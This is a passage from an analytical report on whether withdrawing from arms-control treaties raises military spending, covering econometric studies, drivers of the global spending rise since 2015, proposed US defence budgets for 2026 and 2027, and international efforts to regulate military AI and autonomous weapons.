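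Spending also slowed after treaties that do not restrict weapons purchases, such as those on the treatment of prisoners, so it is doubtful that the limits themselves caused the restraint. Spending may have slowed because a crisis had passed. Unusually high or low spending also tends to return to its normal level, with or without a treaty.

If treaties restrain total military spending for only three years, most have little effect on it by the time they end. The ABM Treaty was in force for 30 years, the INF Treaty for 31 and New START for 15. Koubi's results therefore count against the idea that total spending should surge after a country leaves a treaty. They are weaker evidence about spending on particular weapons. A government can obey a ban on one type of weapon and spend the money on another, as both superpowers did after the first SALT agreement. Its total spending would then return to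 normal even though the ban was still keeping it from buying the banned weapon.

Lippert and Jordan Becker offer a reason why treaties and low spending go together. They examined 29 European agreements on conventional forces since 1918 and found that the stronger side accepted a loss of relative military power in only seven. Their theory, which correctly predicted 23 of the 29 cases, is that such a concession normally requires a shortage of money or other resources, though a shortage alone is not enough. A government that cannot afford its army may therefore both cut spending and sign a treaty, which makes the treaty look more effective than it was.

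The other 22 agreements left the existing balance of power in place, so many of their limits may not have constrained governments when they signed. The limits could have started to constrain them later, if one side grew richer or more ambitious.

Koubi's findings also depend on old and incomplete spending figures. Barnum and colleagues have compiled a newer dataset, available through Our World in Data's *Military spending*, that covers 1816 to 2023. They warn that missing values and measurement errors threaten the validity of existing findings on military spending. Researchers could use the dataset to repeat Koubi's test and extend it to the years in which the ABM, INF and CFE treaties broke down.

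### What moves military budgets

The risk of war has a large effect on military spending. Across 165 countries between 1950 and 2000, each additional percentage point in a country's risk of entering a deadly dispute in a given year went with about 3 per cent more military spending, after allowing for economic output, actual fighting, politics, and the budgets of friends and enemies. The risk for each year was estimated using only information available beforehand.

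By that estimate, a country whose risk rose from 2 to 7 per cent would spend roughly 15 per cent more. For the United States in 2025, a rise in risk of one percentage point would have meant about $29 billion in extra spending, 11 times the US Army's fiscal 2027 request for its two new missiles in the INF range. The comparison is rough, because an average for 165 countries may not fit a superpower, but it shows that a change in perceived danger could easily hide the effect of a treaty exit on spending.

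Walsh, Isomitdinov and Lee (2025), in *Military spending and the fear hypothesis*, used generative AI to estimate threats based on how close potential enemies were and how much those enemies spent. Their results varied with the statistical method, but overall they found that threats raised spending, especially in recent years. This is some evidence that states respond to rivals' budgets, but it does not show that leaving a treaty triggers that response.

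*A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Determinants Influencing Military Expenditure* (Bachtiar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 earlier studies covering 20,023 observations. War, enemies and the existing level of military spending were associated with higher budgets. GDP, democracy, regime type and alliances showed no strong correlation. Surprisingly, a separate variable for threats also showed none, perhaps because the original studies measured threats in different ways. Arms-control treaties are not among the influences the paper reports.

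This GDP result conflicts with that of Kılıç, who compared the G7 rich democracies with the large emerging economies of BRICS+ and found GDP to be the dominant influence. Part of the disagreement may come from whether researchers measure spending in dollars or as a share of GDP. Kılıç also found that G7 budgets respond strongly to income in the long run but only weakly in the short run. Economic growth could therefore explain why a G7 country spends more ten years after leaving a treaty, but it would not explain a jump in the first two years well.

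Allies' responses to American spending also complicate the comparison. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) estimates how 13 NATO members responded to changes in American military spending from 1970 onwards. When the United States unexpectedly raised its spending by one percentage point of GDP, its allies raised theirs by 0.1 to 0.2 points over the next four years, then returned to their earlier path. So if European budgets rise after the United States leaves a treaty, Europeans may be responding to American spending rather than to the end of the treaty. The study did not estimate how adversaries responded, which a test of an arms race would require.

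Alliances can also reduce military spending. Between 1950 and 2001, countries with democratic allies tended to spend less, probably because they could rely on those allies for help. These opposite effects may be why researchers who pool many studies find no clear correlation between alliances and spending.

### Spending booms and their causes

Researchers can also start with large increases in spending and look for their causes. *Defense Spending* (Balima, Bebee and colleagues, 2026), a set of annexes to an International Monetary Fund report, identifies 215 booms between 1946 and 2024. A boom begins when military spending, averaged over two years, rises by at least one percentage point of GDP. Ninety-nine of the booms came just after or shortly before a conflict on the country's own territory.

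The researchers asked an AI model, GPT-5, to classify the main cause of each of the other 116 booms, then checked its answers by hand. The choices were foreign threats, alliance commitments, economic conditions, domestic unrest and unclear causes. Arms races counted as foreign threats. There was no category for leaving an arms-control treaty, so the classification could not have identified treaty exits as a separate cause, even if some booms had followed one.

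For the United States, they found three booms that were plausibly independent of the economy and domestic unrest, starting in 1949, 1965 and 1980. None followed an American exit from an arms-control treaty, and the last began while the United States was observing the limits of SALT II. This is good evidence that the largest peacetime build-ups can start without a treaty exit. It is not evidence about smaller increases, because one percentage point of American GDP is now roughly $300 billion a year.

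### What leaving a treaty does to diplomacy

The best statistical work on treaty withdrawal concerns diplomacy and covers treaties of every kind. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) asked whether other governments become less willing to make agreements with a state that has left a treaty. The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. States left them unilaterally 572 times, and Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave.

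The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in states that belonged to the abandoned treaty with changes in similar states that did not. Schmidt matched the two groups on trade, military capability, democracy and cooperation with the departing state during the previous four years. The outcome was the number of treaties each state ratified that the departing state had already joined.

If both groups would have followed the same trend without the exit, the difference between their changes is its effect. Members of the abandoned treaty ratified 7.9 per cent fewer such agreements over seven years than the comparison group. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour, so the departing state seems to have damaged particular relationships rather than its general reputation.

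Schmidt also tested whether relations had already broken down before the exit. Schmidt treated each exit as if it had happened two years earlier and found no significant fall in ratifications. An earlier quarrel is therefore less likely to explain the result, but an event in the same year as the announcement still could.

Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. The data stop in 2010, and Schmidt left out bilateral treaties because the records usually do not show which side ended them. The sample therefore omits the American exits from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, the end of New START and the recent departures from the landmine ban. It also omits states that stop complying without formally leaving, as Russia did with the CFE Treaty in 2007.

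The study does not measure military spending, but its result could matter for budgets in the long run. If leaving one treaty makes it harder to negotiate a replacement, weapons may stay unlimited for longer. The effect could also spread beyond arms control, since Schmidt found that exits from security and economic treaties reduced cooperation on other subjects.

### Who leaves, and when

Researchers have also studied what leads a government to reject or leave a treaty. One study used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that accompany an outcome in a small number of cases. It covered 24 American decisions on arms-control treaties between 1963 and 2021, of which nine were refusals or withdrawals and 15 were decisions to join or extend. Two combinations of conditions account for most of the refusals and withdrawals.

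In one combination of conditions, a Democratic president faced a treaty that seemed to restrict the United States more than other powers. Bill Clinton, for example, refused to sign the landmine ban, which Russia and China also stayed out of. In the other, a Republican president had a strong conservative group in the Senate, as Donald Trump did when he left the INF and Open Skies treaties. The analysis fits 21 of the 24 decisions. It cannot explain why George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty, because the United States made two other nuclear treaties under the same conditions.

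Only Republican presidents withdrew from treaties in force during those years. Conservatives who distrust arms control often also want a stronger military, so an election could lead to both a withdrawal and a larger defence budget without either causing the other. Researchers therefore have to allow for domestic politics, as well as foreign threats, as a possible common cause. But the 24 decisions include just three withdrawals, too few to measure how much the president's party matters, and the analysis does not cover spending.

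### Why the effect is hard to isolate

A common cause can make leaving a treaty appear to raise military spending even when it doesn't. Suppose a treaty has 100 members, and 20 of them face a new threat. The threat leads all 20 to raise military spending by 15 per cent and eight of them to leave the treaty. The other 80 keep their spending flat, and four of them leave for other reasons. Leaving itself has no effect on any member's spending.

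The 12 states that left nevertheless raised spending by an average of 10 per cent, while the 88 that stayed raised it by about 2 per cent. A simple comparison would attribute the difference of eight percentage points to the exits. Comparing only threatened states correctly shows that leaving had no effect, because those that left and those that stayed both raised spending by 15 per cent.

That correction requires a good measure of threat from before the exit. Using a later measure can cause the opposite mistake, an underestimate of the exit's effect. If leaving a treaty alarms a rival and makes it more hostile, that hostility is one of the ways the exit raises spending, and subtracting it as an independent threat removes part of the effect.

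The same difficulty arises when tensions ease. *Military Spending, the Peace Dividend, and Fiscal Adjustment* points out that earlier studies treated any fall in military spending as a peace dividend, although the fall alone does not show how much of it resulted from lower international tension. A treaty signed while tensions are easing can easily get credit for cuts that governments would have made anyway.

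Reverse causation is a separate problem, because a government may leave a treaty in order to buy a forbidden weapon it has already decided to buy. Japan, for example, was planning its giant battleships before it gave notice in 1934. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) warn of a similar problem in studying whether military spending leads to conflict. Countries may spend more because they expect a war, which would make spending look more dangerous than it is.

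Spending can also rise before a treaty ends, because a government expects to leave it. American missile-defence funding rose by more than 60 per cent between fiscal 2001 and 2002, then fell by about 5 per cent in fiscal 2003. The administration was already planning to leave the ABM Treaty in mid-2001, but the treaty did not legally end until June 2002. A comparison based on the legal end therefore shows only the fall and leaves out the much larger rise before it.

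Schmidt dated exits by their announcement because other governments can react as soon as they hear the news. But budgets may change even earlier, since officials can plan an exit and the related spending long before they announce either.

### A $2 billion programme in a $954 billion budget

A new missile programme that costs $2 billion a year would make up 0.2 per cent of the $954 billion that the United States spent on its military in 2025. Total spending changes by far more than that every year for other reasons. In Benmelech and Monteiro's data, which cover 161 countries over 75 years, spending rose or fell by an average of 12 per cent a year.

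A rough calculation shows how many exits a researcher would need. If yearly changes follow a bell curve, an average movement of 12 per cent corresponds to a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 15 per cent. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases:

uncertainty = 15 per cent ÷ √(number of exits)

With nine exits, the uncertainty is 5 percentage points, so nine governments whose exits had no effect could easily show an average rise of 5 per cent by chance. Researchers usually treat an effect as more than luck only if it is about twice the uncertainty. Detecting an effect of 0.2 per cent by that standard would take 22,500 exits, or 2,500 if the countries' budgets were only a third as variable.

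Better statistical controls would reduce these numbers, but not to the handful of exits that have happened. Studies of total spending can detect only a large effect, such as a general rearmament, and could miss a government's purchase of every weapon the treaty had banned.

Dividing budgets into broad categories helps a little. Balima and colleagues use data on 35 members of NATO and the European Union from 1965 to 2020 that separate spending on equipment, personnel, infrastructure and operating costs. A researcher could use these data to exclude pay rises and fuel bills, but the equipment category would still combine ground-launched missiles with trucks and fighter aircraft.

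### A better test

A better test would follow individual weapons. It would compare the last budget plan drawn up before anyone expected the exit with what the government later spent on the weapon the treaty had limited. This is possible for the United States because its defence budgets usually include projections for several years ahead.

The test also needs comparison programmes. Some should be close substitutes that the treaty allowed, such as missiles on ships, to show whether money only moved from one programme to another. Others should be unrelated weapons that the same politicians fund in response to the same threats, to show how much spending would probably have risen anyway. The table shows a hypothetical example for the fourth year after a state gives notice that it will leave a ban on land-based missiles.

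| Budget line | Planned before the exit | Actually spent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, previously banned | $0.2 billion | $2.2 billion | +$2.0 billion |
| Similar missiles for ships and aircraft | $3.0 billion | $2.4 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Unrelated weapons, such as artillery | $10.0 billion | $12.0 billion | +$2.0 billion |

Spending on the banned missiles exceeded the plan by $2 billion, but $0.6 billion of that was probably shifted from missiles for ships and aircraft. Spending on both kinds together was $4.6 billion, compared with a planned $3.2 billion. Unrelated weapons cost 20 per cent more than planned. If spending on missiles had exceeded the plan by the same 20 per cent without the exit, it would have been about $3.8 billion. The estimated effect of leaving is therefore roughly $0.8 billion, less than half of the $2 billion in the first row.

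The $0.8 billion estimate depends on the comparison programmes. It would be too high if a threat increased demand for missiles more than for artillery. Programme documents could show whether the armed services asked for more missiles of every kind or only for those the treaty had banned.

Researchers should repeat the comparison starting from the first credible sign of an exit, the formal notice and the date of legal effect. They should also run it on dates when no exit occurred and on weapons that no treaty limited. For example, 40 budget lines and 25 possible dates give 1,000 combinations. If the gap after the real exit is larger than in 950 of them, chance is an unlikely explanation. If 300 show a gap at least as large, the exit does not stand out from ordinary changes in budgets.

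Researchers can also compare states that left a treaty with states that stayed. Finland has left the landmine ban and Norway has not, although both border Russia. If leaving raises total spending, and doesn't just change what a government buys, Finland's spending on border defences should exceed its earlier plans by more than Norway's does. Finland's border with Russia is much longer, so the comparison should use changes from each country's own plans instead of total amounts.

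There would be strong evidence that leaving a treaty raises spending if money for the banned weapon rose well above earlier plans, comparison programmes grew by less, and the government added the money without cutting substitutes. The effect should also be largest where the treaty's limit had been binding. Sceptics would have a stronger case if spending on banned and unrelated weapons rose together, if the increase was already in plans drawn up before anyone expected the exit, or if states that stayed in the treaty raised spending just as much.

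To test for an arms race, researchers would have to apply the same method to the rival's programmes. Where budgets are secret, they would have to use test flights, factory expansion and deployments instead. A single response would show action-reaction, but showing a self-feeding spiral would require several rounds of increases, each larger than the last.

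## What else explains the rise in military spending since 2015?

World military spending rose for the eleventh year in a row in 2025, to $2,887 billion. The rise began four years before the United States left the INF Treaty, and about half of the increase since 2016 came in Europe. War and the fear of war fit that pattern better than the end of treaties does. Economic growth, especially in Asia, and NATO's spending targets account for much of the rest.

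SIPRI publishes 2025 spending and real growth since 2016 for each region and the largest spenders. Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed to the world increase of about $850 billion.

| Region or country | Spending in 2025 (billion dollars) | Real growth, 2016–25 | Approximate share of the world increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 864 | 102% | 51% |
| – Central and Western Europe | 580 | 81% | 30% |
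| – Russia | 190 | 96% | 11% |
| – Ukraine | 84 | 1,501% | 9% |
| Asia and Oceania | 681 | 48% | 26% |
| – China | 336 | 62% | 15% |
| Americas | 1,065 | 13% | 14% |
| – United States | 954 | 11% | 11% |
| Middle East | 218 | 36% | 7% |
| Africa | 58 | 45% | 2% |

The United States still accounts for a third of world military spending, but its military budget grew more slowly than its economy, falling from 3.4 to 3.1 per cent of GDP.

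### War and the fear of war

Russia seized Crimea in March 2014, and world military spending began to rise the next year. The International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office dates the increase from 2014 and attributes it largely to geopolitical tensions.

In Europe, military spending rose slowly at first. By NATO's figures, its European members and Canada spent 106 per cent more in 2025 than in 2014, after inflation. Hallam (2026), in *European NATO defense spending rose by almost 20% in 2025*, reports growth of 19.6 per cent in 2025 and about the same in 2024. Together, these figures imply that spending grew by an average of only about 4 per cent a year between 2014 and 2023. Nearly three-fifths of the increase therefore came in 2024 and 2025, after governments had had time to raise their budgets in response to the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

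Distance from Russia matters too. NATO estimates, reported in ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), that Lithuania will spend 5.33 per cent of its GDP on defence in 2026, Estonia 5.11, Latvia 4.92 and Poland 4.68. All four border Russia. Most other allies will spend between 2 and 3 per cent. Russia and Ukraine account for about a fifth of the world increase in military spending since 2016, and Ukraine spent 40 per cent of its GDP on its military in 2025.

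The wars in the Middle East explain less of the world total. Military spending there grew more slowly than the world average over the decade and rose by only 0.1 per cent in 2025, although the figures leave out the United Arab Emirates, Syria and Yemen. Israel's spending grew by only about 12 per cent in the six years to 2022, the year before the Gaza war began, and then by 97 per cent from 2022 to 2025. But a war does little to raise a country's spending if its government cannot find the money. Iran's official spending fell in 2025, the year it fought a 12-day war with Israel, because inflation outpaced the budget, although Iran also pays for missiles and drones with oil revenue outside that budget.

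The clearest evidence that fighting raises spending comes from India, which fought Pakistan in May 2025. India had already passed its budget for the year, and it then raised planned spending on military aircraft by 50 per cent. Few other cases allow a comparison of a government's spending plans just before and just after a conflict.

### Doubts about the United States, and NATO's targets

Many American allies are less sure than they were that the United States would defend them. Donald Trump has hinted during his second term that the United States might leave NATO, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025* (2026). SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) cites growing uncertainty over American support as one reason Australia, Japan and the Philippines are spending more.

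These doubts cannot have started the rise, because Trump first took office in 2017, and they do not explain the jump of 2024 very well, because he returned to office only in January 2025. But they have probably helped to keep European spending growing so fast. An earlier study found that NATO members tended to follow American military spending up and down, at least for a few years. In 2025, however, American spending fell by 7.5 per cent, while European NATO members raised theirs faster than at any time since 1953. They seem to be replacing American forces rather than following the American example.

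Fear of losing American protection is also hard to separate from American pressure to spend. In 2025 Taiwan pledged to raise its military spending towards 5 per cent of GDP by 2030, after Trump called for 10 per cent. China was holding larger and more complex exercises around the island at the time, which gave Taiwan its own reason to spend more.

NATO's spending target put more formal pressure on its members, who agreed in 2014 to spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence by 2024. Only three met that level at the time, according to Defence Matters. Members set the target a few months after Russia seized Crimea, so the same threat lay behind both the target and some of the later spending.

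Even so, the target seems to have had an effect of its own. By ICDS's count, 24 allies spent more than 2 per cent of GDP in 2025, 12 of them only just. So many would be unlikely to end up so close to 2 per cent if governments were responding to danger alone. The best example is Spain, which is far from Russia and opposes NATO's newer, higher target, yet raised its military spending by 50 per cent in 2025, to 2.1 per cent of GDP. The target probably explains more about reluctant spenders like Spain, and the Russian threat more about countries like Poland, which was already far above 2 per cent.

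In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to raise spending to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 per cent for core military spending and 1.5 per cent for related purposes such as infrastructure and civil preparedness. The agreement came too late to explain much of the rise up to 2025, but it could be the main cause of increases over the next decade. The European allies and Canada expect to spend about $634 billion in 2026, or 2.53 per cent of their combined GDP. Raising that to 3.5 per cent would add roughly $240 billion a year even if their economies did not grow. European military budgets will therefore probably keep rising after New START expires, whether or not its expiry affects them.

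Such a long rise would be unusual. The spending booms that researchers at the International Monetary Fund identified typically last nearly three years and raise military spending by 2.7 percentage points of GDP, according to Global Issues' *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (2026). Poland's military spending has risen by almost that much since 2016, from 1.9 to 4.5 per cent of GDP. Germany's has risen by only 1.2 points, but its government has pledged to reach 3.5 per cent by 2029.

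### Growing economies

Economic growth alone explains some of the rise. China's military spending has kept pace with its economy. India's grew by 39 per cent over the decade, but as a share of GDP it fell from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent.

World military spending rose from 2.2 to 2.5 per cent of GDP between 2016 and 2025. If the share had stayed at 2.2 per cent, spending in 2025 would have been about $2,540 billion, $350 billion less than it was. By that estimate, economic growth accounts for about three-fifths of the increase in spending, and the higher share of GDP accounts for the rest. The split is uncertain because SIPRI rounds the percentages, and small rounding differences would change it considerably.

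Countries differ widely in how much of their increase came from economic growth and how much from giving the military a larger share of the economy. In Germany, almost all of it came from the larger share, which roughly doubled from 1.1 to 2.3 per cent while the economy grew slowly.

Keeping military spending at a steady share of GDP is still a political choice. After the Soviet Union collapsed, governments let military spending fall to nearly half its earlier peak as a share of world GDP, according to the Independent Evaluation Office of the IMF. China could also have let its share fall as it grew richer, so economic growth explains how it could afford a larger military without much strain but not why it wanted one.

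### Industry, politics and accounting

Governments also spend on their militaries to support domestic industry. Türkiye's military spending grew by 94 per cent over the decade, and a special fund for its arms industry made up 22 per cent of that spending in 2025. SIPRI considers investment in the arms industry the main reason for Türkiye's latest increase, ahead of its military operations in Iraq, Somalia and Syria. Spain launched an industrial plan for defence in April 2025, with $11.8 billion for that year.

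Domestic politics often determines how quickly a government can raise military spending. In 2025 Germany exempted military spending above 1 per cent of GDP from its constitutional limit on borrowing so that it could borrow to rearm. Britain cut foreign aid to free up money for defence, but its military spending still fell by 2 per cent that year. However, 12 of the 15 largest military spenders increased their budgets in 2025. Domestic pressures are unlikely to have led so many countries to do this at the same time without a shared outside cause.

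Accounting can distort the spending figures for any single year. SIPRI counts American aid to Ukraine as American spending, so the lack of new aid in 2025 also lowered the world total. World spending rose by 2.9 per cent that year, but spending outside the United States rose by 9.2 per cent, so the world total understates the build-up elsewhere.

NATO's targets give members a reason to define military spending broadly. Italy reportedly tried in 2025 to include the cost of a bridge to Sicily in its military-related spending. NATO's estimate of Canadian spending was $5 billion higher than SIPRI's, and NATO did not publish enough detail to explain the difference. In March 2026 the alliance announced that every member had met the 2 per cent target in 2025, but by July revised figures showed that Albania, Czechia and Slovenia had missed it.

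These discrepancies are far too small to explain a worldwide increase of 41 per cent. But SIPRI warns that inflated figures can affect how threatened other countries feel. A rival might then acquire more weapons in response to an overstated increase.

### How well does the treaty explanation fit?

World military spending rose in each of the four years before the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. The earlier American exit from the ABM Treaty and Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty are unlikely to have started that rise, since European spending fell between 2007 and 2014. Spending surged in 2024 and 2025, after Russia suspended New START and withdrew from the CFE Treaty in 2023. But by 2023 Russia was already fighting the war in Ukraine, which had alarmed European governments.

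Countries that left treaties did not, as a group, increase their spending the most. The United States withdrew from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, but its spending rose by only 11 per cent over the decade. Spending in Central and Western Europe rose by 81 per cent, although no country there withdrew from a major arms-control treaty until Lithuania left the cluster-munition ban in March 2025. China belonged to none of the treaties that limited American and Russian missiles. Russia is the exception. It suspended or left several treaties and nearly doubled its spending, but most countries fighting a war as large as the one in Ukraine would have increased their spending greatly even if they had stayed in their treaties.

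Military spending can rise sharply in a country that stays in its arms-control treaties. Norway, which stayed in the landmine ban, increased its spending by 166 per cent between 2016 and 2025, and Finland, which left, increased its spending by 87 per cent. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of leaving, because Finland left after those years and Norway's total includes its aid to Ukraine.

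Defenders of the treaty explanation can reasonably reply to such comparisons that the end of a treaty affects the countries it protected, which may not be the ones that left. The INF Treaty banned a class of missile that threatened Europe in particular, so its end could well alarm European governments more than the American one. Wulf (2025), in *When Is Enough, Enough?*, describes a new arms race in Europe while the arms-control agenda "lies in shambles". Wulf thinks NATO's overall conventional superiority could give it a chance to stop the race and perhaps resume talks.

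On this view, wars and treaty exits both added to the same fear of Russia, and no one can neatly separate their effects. A European finance minister deciding on a budget in 2024 knew that Russia had invaded its neighbour, built missiles the INF Treaty banned and stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces. But the timing suggests that the loss of treaties had a modest effect, because European and Canadian spending grew slowly from 2014 to 2023, a period that includes the four years after the INF Treaty ended.

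Treaty exits may also affect what governments buy more than how much they spend. The proposed American budget for 2027 illustrates the amounts involved.

### American budgets for 2026 and 2027

In April 2026 Trump asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for national defence in fiscal 2027. Of this, $1.15 trillion would come through ordinary annual funding and $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that allows the Senate to pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Axios' *What's inside Trump's $1.5 trillion Pentagon blueprint* (2026) reports that the administration promoted the request as exceeding "even the Reagan buildup".

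The size of the proposed increase depends on what it is compared with:

- The ordinary annual request is 28 per cent above the 2026 level, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump proposes $1.5 trillion defense budget, banking on $350 billion from reconciliation* (2026).
- The Pentagon's share of the request, $1.45 trillion, is 44 per cent above the $1.01 trillion that the Congressional Research Service gives for 2026.
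- The full $1.5 trillion is 66 per cent above the $901 billion that Congress approved for 2026, the figure in Al-Monitor's *US defense chief presses for massive Pentagon spending boost* (2026). That figure apparently leaves out money from an earlier reconciliation law.

The 44 per cent figure is probably the fairest, because it includes one-time money in both years. This one-year increase would be nearly as large as the increase in the Pentagon's funding between 1980 and 1985, though the earlier figure is adjusted for inflation.

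US officials have given several reasons for seeking a $1.5 trillion defence budget. On 4 December 2026 Trump told a defence forum in California that China was engaged in "the largest and most consequential defense build-up in modern times", according to The Korea Times' *Trump pushes for approval of $1.5 trillion defense budget to counter China* (2026). This is an action-reaction argument, although China's military burden has barely changed in a decade. The next day his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the money would pay for munitions, drones, ships and artificial intelligence, and cited the wars in Iran and Ukraine. He also argued that companies would not invest in new factories without a larger budget. New START had expired ten months earlier, but neither news report includes this among the reasons.

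The war with Iran cannot explain the proposed increase in the Pentagon's budget, because the government had largely prepared the request before the war began. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Trump had wanted a large increase before the war, and the request left out the cost of the fighting. The war became part of the case for more spending only later. In June the White House asked separately for another $67.1 billion for the Pentagon, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. Only about $17 billion of that would cover operations, training, lost equipment and similar costs. Most of the rest would speed up purchases of munitions, drones and other technology. The missiles used in the war are a strong reason to buy more, but by July the war had cost $37.5 billion, less than a tenth of the proposed increase.

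Senators saw a similar threat but wanted to fund the military differently. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, released in November, recommends $1.07 trillion, almost exactly what the president requested for the activities in that bill. It cites increasingly close cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, low munitions stocks and limited factory capacity. The committee calls this the largest annual defence investment in American history in real terms, but notes that it would equal 3.22 per cent of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

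The senators objected to paying for long-term purchases with one-time money. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defence subcommittee, said deterring America's adversaries was "a project bigger than one-time surges of cash" (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). About half of the funds from the 2025 reconciliation law were still uncommitted almost a year after it passed. The bill would therefore move nearly $69 billion of the president's reconciliation request into the annual budget.

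Little of the 2027 request goes to weapons that treaties once prohibited. The clearest examples are the Golden Dome missile shield, at $17.9 billion, and the Army's Precision Strike Missile and Dark Eagle, at about $2.6 billion together. Even if all of that money were new, it would be less than 5 per cent of the proposed increase in the Pentagon's budget. The administration asked for $43.4 billion, more than twice as much, to begin multi-year contracts for munitions such as Patriot interceptors, which neither the ABM nor the INF Treaty limited. The Pentagon's nuclear request is even larger, but most of it pays for programmes planned under New START.

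By 5 December Congress had not approved any of these sums for 2027. *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (Hadley, 2026) reported that the Pentagon began the fiscal year under a stopgap law that froze its funding at the 2026 level until 11 December. Under such a law, the Pentagon generally cannot start new programmes or increase production. The $350 billion in one-time money looked especially doubtful, since both chambers' budget plans last summer allowed only $60 billion for defence, and Democrats will take control of Congress in January. Golden Dome depends heavily on that money because the administration put $17.1 billion of its $17.9 billion request for the programme into reconciliation. The Senate bill would move only $9.4 billion into the annual budget.

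## Is there an arms race in military AI, and how much is being spent?

No dedicated binding treaty limits military AI, so states have none to withdraw from, but governments are still asking for much more money for it. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for a single office that buys autonomous weapons is more than twice its combined request for Golden Dome and the Army's new INF-range missiles. This is an arms race if rivals are responding to one another, rather than each adopting a technology that has become cheap and useful. There is strong evidence that Russia and Ukraine are responding to each other. It is plausible that the United States and China are doing so with drones, and the evidence is weak for most other military uses of AI.

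### Limits without an exit clause

Military AI means machine-learning systems used in weapons, targeting, intelligence, command or logistics. The laws of war apply to these systems, so an army may not use them to attack civilians. But few binding international rules deal specifically with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes such standards as "virtually non-existent". The other limits are national directives, political declarations, UN resolutions and companies' promises about what they will sell, all of which can weaken without anyone giving notice.

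The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Many new ones need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive that review in urgent cases. A later secretary could rewrite the directive without approval from Congress or any other government.

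Priorities can change while a directive remains in force. In an AI strategy he signed in January 2026, Pete Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

Political declarations have lost support too. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed, though not China or Russia. A separate series of summits, REAIM, began in the Netherlands the same year. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action". The next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, ended on 5 February 2026, the day New START expired. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed its list of 20 principles. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South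 Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

The 2026 text was somewhat more specific than the earlier one, which may have deterred some governments. Even so, the American change of position between Seoul and A Coruña is probably military AI's closest equivalent to a treaty withdrawal. It can't have started the growth in American spending, because the Pentagon had already requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in June 2025.

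### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on them in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December.

| Date | Body | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| December 2024 | General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
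| November 2025 | First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| December 2025 | General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| October 2026 | First Committee | 163 | – | – |

The latest figure comes from *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, published by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Support has barely changed in three years, but these totals count Fiji and China equally. In 2024, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and 15 states abstained, including China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Several of these states were investing heavily in such weapons. The United States neither voted against nor abstained that year.

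By November 2025 the United States had moved closer to Russia's position. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that both countries opposed two broader resolutions on military AI. One, on AI and international security, still passed the committee by 166 votes to 5. The other, on AI in nuclear command systems, divided states far more.

When that nuclear text, which demanded that human control be maintained over these systems, came to a later vote, 118 states supported it, 9 opposed it and 44 abstained. According to the UN, the opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states (North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States). The vote is better evidence that these six governments do not want the General Assembly telling them how to run their nuclear forces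 than that they all want machines to launch nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The talks that could produce binding rules take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty has 128 members and five protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

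In September 2026 members agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The definition matters because a limit constrains states only if it covers weapons they want to build. China, for example, has supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but its definition includes only weapons that, among other criteria, nobody can switch off, so the ban would cover little that any army plans to buy.

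The convention's review conference followed in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail what happened to the proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a stronger result, so his judgements are partisan, but he records specific changes of wording.

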